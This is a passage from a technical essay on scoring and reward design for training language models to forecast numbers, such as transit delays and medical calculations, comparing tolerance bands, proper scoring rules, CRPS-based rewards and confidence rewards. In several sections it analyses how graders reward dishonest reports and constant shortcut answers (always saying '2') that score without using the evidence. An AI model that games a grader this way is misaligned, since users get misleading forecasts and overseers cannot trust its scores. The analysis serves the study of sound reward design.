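
The random-width argument also suggests how to fix a pass/fail grader. Let $M$ be the largest error that any sensible report could make, such as the length of the longest possible delay. If the grader draws its tolerance uniformly between 0 and $M$, the expected reward for a report $x$ is

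$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}|x - Y|}{M}.$$

This is highest when the average absolute error is lowest, so the best report is the median. If the grader instead makes two uniform draws and uses the larger one, the chance of passing is $1 - (e/M)^2$ and the expected reward is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}(x-Y)^2}{M^2},$$

which is highest at the mean. A grader that only ever returns 0 or 1 can therefore reward an honest median or an honest mean, depending on how it chooses its tolerance. In practice a developer would compute the pass probability and use it as the reward, which gives the same average without the noise of the random draw.

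The main drawback is a weak signal close to the answer. With $M$ set to 3,752 minutes, the longest incident in the New York data, a forecast that is off by 10 minutes earns 0.997 and one that is off by 40 earns 0.989. Under the version for the mean, the two rewards differ by about one part in ten thousand. If the grader actually drew its tolerances at random, eight forecasts that were each 40 minutes off would all pass 92% of the time, and the model would then learn nothing from them, just as it learns nothing when all eight fail.

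A smaller $M$ strengthens the signal but brings back the cut-off. How much the cut-off matters depends on whether the target is the median or the mean. For the exponential belief, a cut-off of 120 minutes leaves the best report about a minute below the median. Getting equally close to the mean requires a cut-off of about 176 minutes, and real delays with a longer tail would need a higher one.

Developers who want the median have two better options. They can cap delays at three hours in both the forecast and the reference. The median stays the same as long as it is under three hours, and $M$ falls from 3,752 to 180. They can also score the difference between logarithms, first adding one minute to each number because zero has no logarithm. This preserves the order of the delays, so the best report is still the median. A forecast of 13 minutes for a 10-minute delay would then lose 2.9% of the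 reward instead of 0.08%. Neither method works for the mean, which depends on how long the longest delays last.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation nearly cancels any factor that multiplies all the rewards, so the choice of $M$ hardly matters, provided it is large enough to avoid a cut-off. But the division also removes information needed to learn the mean. Suppose a model samples two forecasts, 38 and 42 minutes. The one closer to the actual delay scores +1 and the other scores −1, whether the delay lasts 45 minutes or 400. Under squared error, the 400-minute delay should raise the forecast much more. Because it doesn't, the updates balance when half of the delays lie on each side of the forecasts, which is the condition for the median. Larger groups behave similarly when their samples are close together. A developer who wants the mean should therefore remove the division, as Bereket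 and Leskovec did to get calibrated probabilities.

A reward also needs a rule for replies that contain no number. The transit comparison that used negative error as the reward counted an unreadable reply as an error of $d$ minutes, so a very unsure model could get a higher reward by leaving the number out. For example, if the model's belief is exponential with a mean of 62.8 minutes, like the delays from signal and switch problems, the best forecast has an average error of 43.5 minutes. With $d = 30$, an unreadable reply then gets a higher reward on average than any forecast. Under a reward of $1 - e/M$, a developer can give unreadable replies 0, the same as the worst possible forecast, so a model never gains by leaving the number out.

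## The case for scoring a named quantity or a whole distribution

A 5-minute band rewards a forecast that suits neither an agency that needs the mean delay nor a passenger who wants the median. Partial credit rewards a forecast close to the mean or the median only if the cut-off is very wide. On the fifth view, the developer should decide which quantity the model should report and use a score that rewards the model most for reporting it. If different users need different quantities, the developer should score a whole distribution.

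### Matching the score to the quantity

Gneiting advised either disclosing the score in advance or naming a target quantity and using a score consistent with it, such as squared error for the mean or absolute error for the median. In his simulation of a volatile asset price, a pessimist who always forecast 0.05 narrowly beat a statistician on absolute error, although the price averages 1 in the long run. Gneiting then added "Mr. Bayes", who knows everything the statistician knows and also knows which score will be used.

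| Score (lower is better) | Mr. Bayes's report, as a multiple of the true mean | Mr. Bayes | Statistician | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 5.07 | 5.07 | 7.61 |
| Absolute error | 0.455 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Error divided by the outcome | almost 0 | 1.00 | 258,000 | 14,000 |
| Error divided by the forecast | 2.366 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 19.24 |

Mr. Bayes never does worse than the others, but he gives very different numbers for the same price on the same day depending on the score, so someone who sees only his number can't interpret it without knowing which score it was made for. The third row is an extreme case of the downward bias that relative errors produce, because any ordinary forecast has an enormous percentage error when the price is near zero.

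A named quantity can also reflect a user's preference for erring in one direction. A software manager who fears an overrun can ask for the 80% quantile, which the outcome has an 80% chance of falling below. The matching score penalizes each minute of underestimation four times as much as each minute of overestimation. For the exponential belief with a mean of 40 minutes, the best report is about 64 minutes.

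The modal midpoint has essentially one consistent score, but the mean and the quantiles have large families of them. Under mild conditions, the scores for the mean all have the form

$$S(x,y) = \phi(y) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(y-x)$$

for some convex function $\phi$. Squared error comes from $\phi(x) = x^2$. Taking $\phi(x) = -\ln x$ gives $y/x - \ln(y/x) - 1$, which depends only on the ratio of the outcome to the forecast. If the outcome has mean $\mu$, the expected score is $\mu/x + \ln x$ plus a constant, which is lowest at $x = \mu$. So a developer can judge errors in proportion to their size without the low bias in the table's third row.

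Small edits to the scoring rule can still change which report scores best. If a developer multiplies each squared error by the length of the delay, because long delays matter more, the best report changes from the mean to $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]/\mathbb{E}[Y]$. For the exponential belief, that is 80 minutes, twice the mean.

### Rewarding distance directly

The usual way to train a language model to write numbers is to score it digit by digit, which ignores how far off the whole number is. If the right answer is 100, then 101 and 200 each have one wrong digit. In *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) fix this with a reinforcement learning method called GenRe2. It starts from a model with ordinary digit-by-digit training, samples complete numbers from it, and rewards each one with its negative squared error.

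Chen and colleagues tested GenRe2 on 100 tabular regression datasets, using a small network that writes each prediction in eight binary digits. They averaged 128 samples to get the final prediction. GenRe2 lowered the typical error, measured in standardised units, from 0.533 to 0.515, while the best of three rival methods that adjust the digit-level score reached 0.531. The researchers also started from a larger model that reads computer code. Its rank correlation, which measures how well predictions put cases in the right order, rose from 0.935 to 0.967 for the memory use of Python programs and from 0.536 to 0.598 for the running time of GPU code.

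The answers became less varied, as expected for a reward that scores each number separately. The entropy of the model's outputs fell by more than half. When Chen and colleagues drew many samples from each model and kept whichever was closest to the truth, the original model overtook the trained one.

The two experiments reward slightly different quantities. For the tables, Chen and colleagues subtracted the average and divided by the standard deviation before computing the squared error, which leaves the mean as the best report. For the code data, which has extreme outliers, they used a quantile transform, which stretches and squeezes the scale until the training outcomes follow a bell curve. Squared error on a transformed scale rewards the value whose transform equals the average transformed outcome. If the transform is a logarithm, for example, the best report for the exponential belief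 is about 22.5 minutes, which is neither the mean nor the median. Under the quantile transform, the best report is the median if the model's belief matches the overall distribution of training outcomes, but generally not otherwise.

### Very large errors

The most practical objection to distance rewards is that a few very large errors can destabilise training, as Fang and colleagues feared in their transit experiment. How well a developer can answer this objection depends on whether the target is the median or the mean.

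For the median, there is a complete answer. Scoring the gap between logarithms keeps the median as the best report, and so does any other steadily rising function, including a bounded one. With

$$g(y) = \frac{y}{y+30}, \qquad r = 1 - |g(x) - g(y)|,$$

every reward lies between 0 and 1 and there is no cut-off. A forecast of 13 minutes for a 10-minute delay earns 0.95, and a forecast of 40 minutes for the longest New York incident, at 3,752 minutes, earns 0.58.

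For the mean, no such function exists. Gneiting describes a result he calls Osband's principle, after unpublished work from 1985. It implies that any smooth score consistent for the mean changes with the report at a rate of

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x} = h(x)\,(x-y)$$

for some function $h$. The pull of an outcome on the forecast is therefore proportional to its distance. If the forecast is 40 minutes, a 400-minute delay pulls on it 36 times as hard as a 50-minute delay under every such score. A developer who limits that pull is no longer rewarding the mean.

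Many developers still limit the squared-error penalty by clipping the reward, and critics can fairly object that this brings the tolerance band back. Squared error clipped at $d^2$ ranks answers exactly as the transit reward does when $a = 2$, so the best report is again the mean of the delays within $d$ minutes of that report.

The effect of clipping depends on where the clip falls. Chen and colleagues clipped their reward for code at −50, which corresponds to an error of about 7 standard deviations on the transformed scale. A prediction can miss by that much only if it or the outcome is at least 3.5 standard deviations from the centre, and only about one training outcome in 2,000 is that far out. Their clip therefore applies mostly to extreme predictions. On raw delays, by contrast, a clip at 30 minutes would roughly halve the best report for the exponential belief. The agency with an overtime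 budget would lose the most, because delays beyond the clip account for much of its overtime.

### Scoring several answers as one distribution

A developer who scores a whole distribution doesn't have to choose between the mean and the median. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does this for numbers. Let $X$ and $X'$ be two independent draws from the model's distribution $F$, and let $y$ be the outcome. Then

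$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

and lower is better. The first term is the average distance from the draws to the outcome. The second gives back half of the average distance between draws, so the model doesn't lose by spreading its answers when the outcome is uncertain.

An equivalent formula shows why honesty is the best policy:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[y \le z]\big)^2\,dz.$$

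For every length $z$, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the model's probability that the delay lasts at most $z$ minutes with whether it did. If the true distribution is $G$, reporting $F$ raises the expected penalty by $\int (F-G)^2\,dz$, which is zero only when the two match. For the exponential belief, the expected CRPS is 20 minutes for a model that samples from the belief, 27.7 for one that always answers with the median, and 35.6 for one that always answers 5.

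In training, the difficulty is that CRPS gives one score to a whole set of answers, while algorithms such as GRPO need a reward for each answer. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* solves this with a method called Distribution-Aware Reward:

1. The model gives 12 answers to the same question.
2. A program treats them as a distribution and computes its CRPS.
3. The program removes one answer and computes the CRPS of the other 11.
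4. That answer's reward is the amount by which the score got worse without it. If the score improved, the reward is negative.
5. The program repeats this for every answer, and GRPO uses the 12 rewards as usual.

The paper gives an example with a reference of 5 and only three answers: 3, 4 and 8. Their average distance from 5 is 2. Half the average distance between draws, counting each answer's zero distance from itself, is 1.11. Subtracting this from 2 gives a CRPS of 0.89. The table shows the reward calculations.

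| Answer removed | CRPS of the other two | Reward for the answer | Negative squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.11 | −4 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.36 | −1 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 0.36 | −9 |

Squared error ranks 8 last, but Distribution-Aware Reward ranks it level with 4 because 8 is the only answer above the reference. The answer 3 adds little to a set that already contains 4. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average of 0.28, so it would make 4 and 8 more likely and 3 less likely.

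In experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, the method beat squared error on all five real prediction tasks. Its rank correlation for the running time of GPU code was 0.66, compared with 0.60 for squared error and 0.61 for ordinary supervised training. On FreeSolv, a dataset on how readily molecules dissolve in water, its typical error was 2.36 kilocalories per mole, compared with 2.56 for squared error. (A specialised model that uses the molecules' 3D shapes reached 1.48.) These figures come from averaging 32 answers, and the paper suggests that the average improved because errors on opposite sides cancel. On the GPU task, answers fell on both sides of the true value in 53.6% of cases under the new reward and 37.7% under squared error.

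The spread of answers also became more informative. Intervals were built from each model's answers to contain the truth 90% of the time, with the same correction applied to every model's spread. Their coverage missed that target by 3 percentage points under Distribution-Aware Reward, 15 under supervised training and 42 under squared error. Simply rewarding variety didn't help in the same way. Adding an entropy bonus to squared error lowered the rank correlation on the GPU task to 0.52.

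None of the comparisons included a tolerance band. The results are good evidence for scoring answers jointly instead of by separate squared errors, but they don't show how much either method would gain over a pass/fail grader.

### How many samples a distribution needs

Scoring a distribution adds little computation to GRPO training. Forming a distribution takes several answers, and GRPO already draws a group of answers to each question. Computing the rewards took 83 milliseconds of a 208-second training step.

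A small group does bias the score towards narrow distributions. In the formula for a finite set, each answer's zero distance from itself counts towards the average spread, which shrinks that average by a factor of $(K-1)/K$ for $K$ answers. The paper calls the result slightly conservative. We can work out exactly what it favours. If $G(z)$ is the model's belief that the delay lasts at most $z$ minutes, the distribution that maximises the $K$-answer reward is

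$$F(z) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{K}{K-1}\big(G(z) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big),$$

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. This is the belief with a share of $1/(2K)$ cut off each end. With 12 answers, the model would drop the shortest 4% and the longest 4% of delays, and for the exponential belief it would never answer above about 127 minutes. With two answers, it would keep only the middle half. With one answer there is no spread to measure, and the reward turns back into absolute error, which is best at the median.

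A corrected version, called fair CRPS, removes this bias by averaging only over pairs of different answers. For two answers it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|x_1-y| + |x_2-y| - |x_1-x_2|\big).$$

This score is lowest on average when the model samples its answers from the distribution it actually believes, so two answers are enough to reward the right distribution, although the signal is noisier than with 12 answers. *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* (2026) describes fine-tuning a weather model on this two-forecast score, first on one-day forecasts and then on two-day ones. The second stage improved accuracy at every forecast length reported. The fine-tuning adjusted the model's parameters directly through the score instead of using it as a reward, so the result is stronger evidence for the score than for any particular training algorithm.

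### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can also state its uncertainty in words. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer followed by a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$r = c - (q-c)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected Brier penalty is lowest at $q = p$, where the expected reward is $p^2$. The model therefore does best to pick the answer most likely to be correct and report $p$ as its probability.

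This worked well on questions with definite answers. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.37 under a pass/fail reward to 0.03. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.1%. On mathematics, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy again barely changed. The gains were smaller on unfamiliar tasks, where the model trained on HotpotQA still had a gap of 0.21.

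A tolerance band still shifts the answer when the reward also scores confidence. If "correct" means within 5 minutes, the best reply for the exponential belief is "5 minutes, 22% confident". The 22% is useful because a passenger who sees it knows not to rely on the forecast. But the incentive to report 5 instead of the median is stronger, because the expected reward is now $p^2$. Reporting 5 earns about 3.1 times as much as reporting the median, up from about 1.8 times without the confidence reward.

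The choice of penalty also matters. Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score, another standard way to reward honest probabilities, can favor wrong answers. Under that score, an answer with a 22% chance of being correct has an expected reward of about −0.31, even if the model states its confidence honestly, while answering "a million minutes" with zero confidence would get 0. The Brier penalty avoids this because it is never larger than 1.

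When the output is only a probability, scores with the same ideal answer can train noticeably different models. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to forecast yes/no news events with five scores, all of which reward stating the true probability. After 200 steps, the average gap between stated probabilities and outcomes ranged from 0.043 with the logarithmic score to 0.095 with a score that gives most weight to probabilities near one half. The gap was 0.110 before training. Most of the comparison rests on one training run per score, but it suggests that a developer who has named the right quantity should still compare several consistent scores for it.

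Models can also list several possible answers. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) had a model give three different answers in a single reply, each with its own confidence. The reward was the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be plausible, the model averaged 0.77 correct diagnoses per reply. A model trained to give single answers averaged 0.65 different correct diagnoses across three separate replies, and used 1,378 tokens compared with 510 for the multi-answer model. However, the multi-answer model's first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

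A developer would need to change this reward before using it with a tolerance band. Puri and colleagues require the three answers to differ, but 5, 6 and 7 minutes are different answers that can all be within 5 minutes of the same delay. For the exponential belief, those three average 0.65 hits, while 5, 15 and 25 minutes average 0.53, even though they cover far more of the possible delays. Counting at most one hit per reply would fix this.

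On questions with one correct answer, their model's three confidences also tended to add up to 1, although the correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. Doing the same for delays would mislead passengers. Accurate confidences in 5, 15 and 25 minutes would be 22%, 17% and 13%, with a 47% chance that the delay lasts longer than half an hour.

### A comparison with a pass/fail reward

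The closest published test of this view against a pass/fail reward is in *GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which asked a 20-billion-parameter model to predict how much faster one GPU program would run than another. The model gave a probability for each of eight speedup bins on a logarithmic scale. One reward was 1 if the most probable bin was correct. The other two added a bonus based on the whole distribution, using either CRPS or a Brier score over the bins.

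| Reward | Change in speedup recovered (percentage points) | Change in calibration error | Change in forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct bin only | −1.29 | −0.031 | +0.118 |
| Correct bin and CRPS | −1.05 | −0.025 | +0.100 |
| Correct bin and Brier | +2.06 | −0.106 | +0.130 |

The first column measures how useful the forecasts are for choosing which programs to test on real hardware. The Brier bonus clearly improved this usefulness and also made the model's confidence more accurate. CRPS did little, which surprised Khan and colleagues because CRPS gives credit for being close and the Brier score doesn't.

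Forecast error, which started at 0.643, rose under all three rewards. This is weak evidence against scoring distributions, because the error measure used only the bin the model picked as most likely, and all three rewards still gave credit for getting that bin exactly right. Khan and colleagues ranked programs by the mean of the eight-bin distribution but didn't report how accurate that mean was as a forecast. A fairer test would train one model on the distribution score alone and compute its point forecast from the probabilities. The bins also differ from an ordinary tolerance band because their edges don't move with the outcome.

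### Getting one number from a distribution

Most people who ask how long a delay will last want one number. A good distribution can supply whichever one they need, such as the midpoint of the best slot for a dispatcher, the median for a passenger, the mean for an agency or the 80% quantile for a cautious planner.

But to compute that number, the product has to collect many answers and combine them before replying. A passenger who asks a model with this training only once gets a random draw from the model's belief, which might be 2 minutes or 2 hours. The average error of a single draw is 40 minutes, compared with 27.7 for the median. Collecting many answers takes few tokens when the model writes only a number. In one of the molecular experiments with Distribution-Aware Reward, each answer took 7 tokens, so 32 answers took 224. When the model reasoned first, each answer took 2,584 tokens on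 average, so 32 would take about 83,000.

A model that writes out probabilities for a set of ranges, as Khan and colleagues' model did, needs only one reply, and a short program can compute the mean or median from it. If a product will always show a single sampled answer, it makes more sense to name the quantity in the prompt and train with the matching score. For a passenger, the prompt could ask for the length that the delay is as likely to exceed as not, and the reward could be the bounded reward for the median.

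## How wide tolerances are compared with a model's uncertainty

Whether the mathematics so far matters much in practice depends on how real tolerances compare with the gaps between a model's candidate answers. A tolerance of 5% is strict when those answers are 100 and 200, but lenient when they are 100 and 103.

### Bands and gaps

Suppose a model has narrowed a question down to two candidates, $a < b$, and the grader accepts any report within $t$ of the reference. The gap between the candidates determines what pays best:

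- If $b - a > 2t$, no report passes for both candidates, so the model does best to report the likelier one.
- If $t < b - a \le 2t$, some reports between the candidates pass for both, but neither candidate does.
- If $b - a \le t$, either candidate passes whichever is correct, and so does anything between them.

For a relative tolerance of 5%, the boundaries lie at gaps of about 10.5% and 5%.

Confusion over units usually produces possible answers that are far apart. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026) describes a textbook question whose answer is 27 or 113 kilojoules per mole, depending on a unit that the question leaves unclear. A 5% tolerance band is too narrow to cover both answers, so the model has to choose one.

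When two versions of a formula give similar answers, a tolerance band can accept a value between them whichever version is the reference. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 55 medical calculations from patient notes and accepted most formula results within 5% of the reference answer. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) found that one common cause of errors was a model recalling a different version of a formula from the one the benchmark used. The CKD-EPI equation for kidney function, for example, has a 2009 version and a 2021 version. For a 60-year-old man with a blood creatinine of 1.2 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation gives about 65.3 (without its adjustment for Black patients) and the 2021 equation gives about 69.2. Neither number passes when the other is the reference, but anything from 65.8 to 68.6 passes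 for both. A model that is uncertain which version the grader uses therefore gets the highest expected reward by reporting a value such as 67, which neither equation gives.

### When the band covers almost everything

Many beliefs are continuous and have no gaps, so the useful comparison is between the half-width of the band and the standard deviation of the belief. For a normal belief, let the half-width be $k$ standard deviations and let the report lie $d$ standard deviations from the centre. The hit probability is

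$$H = \Phi(k+d) + \Phi(k-d) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

| Half-width (standard deviations) | Report at the centre | Half a standard deviation off | One standard deviation off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38.3% | 34.1% | 24.2% |
| 1 | 68.3% | 62.5% | 47.7% |
| 2 | 95.4% | 92.7% | 84.0% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 99.4% | 97.7% |

Moving half a standard deviation off centre reduces the model's reward by about a ninth with the narrowest band in the table, and hardly at all with the widest. The model also learns very little from GRPO in the bottom row, because eight answers near the centre will nearly always all pass.

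The same happens with a lopsided belief, except that the best report may be far from the median. For the exponential belief about delays, with a mean of 40 minutes, a report of 120 minutes is most likely to pass when the tolerance is 120 minutes. But every report from the median, about 28 minutes, up to 120 minutes passes at least 97.5% of the time, so the grader gives a model little reason to move between them in either direction.

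### What published graders accept

Tolerances outside mathematics are much wider than the one part in ten thousand common within it. *SciBench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) allows a 5% error on problems from college textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) allows between 0.5% and 2% on calculations such as the dose from a radiotherapy beam. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) asks models to watch a video of a room and estimate sizes and distances or count objects. It scores each answer against ten limits, from 5% to 50% in steps of 5, and averages the results, so an answer that is off by 12% meets eight limits and earns 0.8. *SIRI-Bench* (2025), which poses mathematical problems as 3D scenes, counts any answer with an error below 40% as a success in one of its analyses.

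The last column of the table shows how far apart two candidates can be before no single answer passes for both.

| Task | Source | Accepted error | Largest gap one answer can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook science | Wang and colleagues | 5% | 10.5% |
| Medical formulas | Khandekar and colleagues | 5% | 10.5% |
| Medical physics | Nusrat | 0.5% to 2% | 1% to 4.1% |
| Charts without number labels | Zhang and colleagues | 2% | 4.1% |
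| Rooms on video | Yang and colleagues | ten limits, 5% to 50% | 10.5% to 200% |
| Problems in 3D scenes | *SIRI-Bench* | 40% in one analysis | 133% |

Researchers have also used at least three of these tasks as sources of training rewards. Zhang and colleagues used the 2% limit for charts as the cut-off in their GRPO reward. *Chain-of-Spatial-Thoughts* (2026) uses the ten-limit score directly as its GRPO reward for numeric questions about rooms. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match MedCalc-Bench's reference answers.

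Some of these widths come from rounding. Nusrat took 300 questions of each type and difficulty, shifted their decimal inputs at random by up to 0.05%, and recorded how much the answer moved. The band had to cover that movement for 99% of the questions, plus the rounding of the final answer. For most types, the resulting band was 1%. SciBench's 5% is harder to explain this way. Wang and colleagues store reference answers to three decimal places, and this rounding can shift an answer of 0.012 by about 4% but an answer of 2.2 by only about 0.02%.

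Zhang and colleagues set their tolerance for charts by how accurately people read them, and Yang and colleagues chose several tolerances for questions about rooms because exact matching gives no credit for close answers. Both therefore allow for uncertainty about the quantity itself, which the rounding view leaves out.

### Mistakes that fit inside the band

Even a band carefully derived from rounding lets some wrong methods pass. Nusrat listed 97 mistakes a physicist might make, calculated the wrong answer each would produce on 500 sets of numbers at every difficulty level where it applied, and ran the grader on the results. Mistakes that typically changed the answer by at least twice the band's half-width failed in 71% to 100% of cases. Those that typically changed it by less than the half-width failed in at most 48%. In the hardest beam calibrations, the grader never caught a missing correction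 for the polarity of the radiation detector. In its calibration answers, one model made two errors that offset each other closely enough to pass.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out a correction for distance in 19 of 20 calculations of how long to run a treatment beam, which raised its answers by 3.0% to 6.5%. The 1% band rejects all of these answers, but a 5% band would accept the ones with smaller errors. A model trained with the 5% band would earn no extra reward for making the correction in those cases.

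Whether a band is wide can also depend on the question. *Intervention anchors and scientific verification in synthetic vascular predictive representations* (2026) simulates measurements with normally distributed noise of 0.0001 and gives formulas for how often different tolerances reject them. If the true value is also 0.0001, a fixed tolerance of five times the noise accepts a reading with the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. A relative tolerance of 5% can instead be too strict. At a true value of 0.001, it rejects 62% of correct readings because the band is only half as wide as the noise.

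### Typical values that score without the evidence

If a band is wide compared with the spread of the reference answers, a model can score well without looking at the question's evidence. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, 53% of the counting questions have the answer 2. *ReVSI* (2026), which rebuilds the benchmark to remove such shortcuts, reports that always answering "2" scores 62%. The other 9 points must come from questions where the answer is 3, since an answer of 2 is then off by a third and still meets four of the ten limits. If the reference answer is 4 or more, an answer of 2 earns nothing.

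A model can also earn reward on size questions without using the video. Suppose the height of a type of furniture is lognormal, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale, so examples typically differ from the median by about a quarter. A model that has seen no video and always reports the median is within 5% of the true height on 13% of questions and within 50% on 90%. Its average score over the ten limits is 0.59.

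Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how much such habits can raise a score. They trained a text-only model on four fifths of the benchmark's questions and answers and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had covered every question. Without any video, its score on the numeric questions rose from 24.0 to 46.0. They also trained a video model on 10,000 similar questions from other scenes. Its overall score rose 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 without it, so most of the gain may not have depended on the video. *ReVSI* likewise found that several models still scored surprisingly well on object sizes after the researchers replaced every frame with a black image.

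Gains from reinforcement learning are hard to interpret when a constant answer can score well. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, used GRPO with a reward based on relative error, and their 7-billion-parameter model's counting score rose from 39.4 to 59.9. A constant answer of 2 would still score higher. We can't tell from the score alone whether the model got better at counting or just said "2" more often.

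Even a narrow percentage band can let a constant answer pass too often. Most of Nusrat's question types avoid this, since the best constant answer passes at most 8% of the time. But in the hardest beam calibrations, a constant answer passes 29% of the time with a band of only 0.5%, because the correct answers differ so little.

### How much models' answers vary

On well-posed calculations, the best models now have little uncertainty. The four best models that Nusrat tested scored between 99.3% and 100% on calculations, and GPT-6 Astra answered all 300 of its questions correctly. The main difficulty with medical formulas was remembering them. Krohn-Grimberghe found that supplying the formula raised one mid-range model's score from 52% to 81.5%, and estimated that a stronger model, GPT-5.2, would reach 95% to 97%.

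The few remaining errors mostly land far outside the band. Nusrat read all nine answers that the grader had marked wrong for the four best models, and three were off by a factor of ten. In one closer case, Claude Opus 5.5 had used a reference temperature of 20°C, from an international protocol, instead of the 22°C in the American protocol named in the question. This changes the result by about 0.7%, and the band is 0.5%, so a model unsure which temperature to use would maximize its expected reward by answering somewhere between the two results. In-between answers can therefore increase expected reward even under a tight tolerance, though such cases seem to be rare.

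A model's answers vary more when the questions are weaker or messier. Ye and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on each of MedCalc-Bench's 1,047 test questions, giving it web search and a program for the arithmetic. On 85% of the questions, at least four runs agreed to two decimal places, or three agreed and another came close. On the other 15%, the answers varied too much to use.

The reference answers were a larger source of uncertainty. On questions where the runs agreed, 24.8% of the stored answers differed from the new ones by more than 5%. Doctors worked out 50 of the most disputed cases themselves, and the stored answers differed from theirs by 73% on average. A 5% band is far too narrow to cover errors of that size, so even a model that calculates perfectly can't reliably predict what such a grader will accept. The model trained with the recomputed answers matched the doctors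 51.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% for the one trained with the originals.

If errors are normal and centred on zero, the pass rate shows how wide the tolerance band is compared with the errors. A 38% pass rate means the band's half-width is half a standard deviation, and 68% means it is one standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues chose their 2% limit to match human chart readings, but people passed only 78.6% of the questions, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.6%. Their trained 7-billion-parameter model passed 67.1%, which corresponds to about 2.1%. These standard deviations are probably too high for careful readings, because the calculation includes mistakes such as reading the wrong bar. Even so, the band is about as wide as the uncertainty, though this needn't bias readings whose errors are roughly symmetric.

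Distances in videos vary much more. On the distance part of Yang and colleagues' benchmark, *SpaceMCP* (2026) reports a score of 88.3 for a model that can call measuring tools and at most 53.4 for models that had to estimate. The furniture example above, with a standard deviation of 0.3, scored 59 without any video. The estimating models therefore did worse than a lognormal error of roughly 30% would imply, so most of the ten limits are narrower than the models' uncertainty.

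### What an accepted answer guarantees

Defenders of the rounding view can point out, without any measurements, that an accepted answer is never further from the reference than the tolerance. If a grader allows 1% and a model passes, its answer is off by at most 1%, whatever incentives shaped it.

This limits the error on each question the model passes, but the mean of a belief also depends on the outcomes for which the report would fail. Let $p$ be the hit probability of a report $x$, $\mu$ the mean of the belief, and $m$ the average size of the error when the report fails. Then

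$$|x - \mu| \le p\,t + (1-p)\,m.$$

The tolerance limits the first term but does not affect $m$. For the delay forecast of 5 minutes, $p$ is 0.22 and $m$ is 45 minutes, so under the formula the forecast can be up to 36 minutes from the mean. The actual distance is 35 minutes, even though every accepted forecast is within 5 minutes of the truth.

The guarantee becomes more useful as the pass rate rises. A report that passes more than half the time must be within $t$ of the median, because any interval with more than half of the probability contains the median. For the mean, Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far to one side of it, gives

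$$|x - \mu| \le t + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the belief. At a pass rate of 99%, the report is within $t$ plus a tenth of a standard deviation of the mean. At 22%, the formula allows $t$ plus almost two standard deviations.

The best models are now close to the 99% case on well-posed calculations, where nobody wants the mean. Becoming more capable won't bring a forecaster of train delays to that case, because the first alert doesn't contain the necessary information. Signal and switch delays in New York have a standard deviation of 67 minutes, so a 5-minute tolerance is less than a tenth of that.

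## Whether training moves models towards the best-paying answer

A 5-minute band strongly rewards forecasts of short delays, but training may not move a model all the way to the forecast with the highest average reward. Training might stop early, or the algorithm might optimize something slightly different from average reward. The New York transit experiment is the closest published test, because Fang and colleagues trained language models to predict a skewed quantity under a tolerance and then measured the forecasts in several ways.

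### The transit experiment

The 21,092 incident times are heavily skewed, with a median of 13 minutes and a mean of 42.6. Fang and colleagues trained four models, with 100 steps per run and 64 alerts per step. They compared pass/fail, partial credit and the negative of the absolute error as rewards. Their best run started from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and used partial credit with a cut-off $d$ of 10 minutes and a shape setting $a$ of 2.

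| Forecaster | Within 5 minutes | Within 30 minutes | Mean absolute error (minutes) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained language model | 47.1% | 79.1% | 39.9 | 19,443 |
| Best classical model | 34.9% | 81.3% | 30.9 | 13,174 |
| Average for the type of incident | 22.6% | 69.2% | 41.7 | 15,370 |
| Average of all incidents | 3.1% | 37.6% | 50.6 | 17,631 |

Training clearly changed the forecasts. With the best run's prompt, untrained models were within 5 minutes of the truth only 6% to 9% of the time. After 100 training steps, the best run was within 5 minutes more often than any classical model, but its squared error was worse than that of predicting the overall average for every alert.

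We can compare that squared error with a cruder forecast. If the test incidents averaged 42.6 minutes like the rest, a program that always answered "0 minutes" would have a squared error of about

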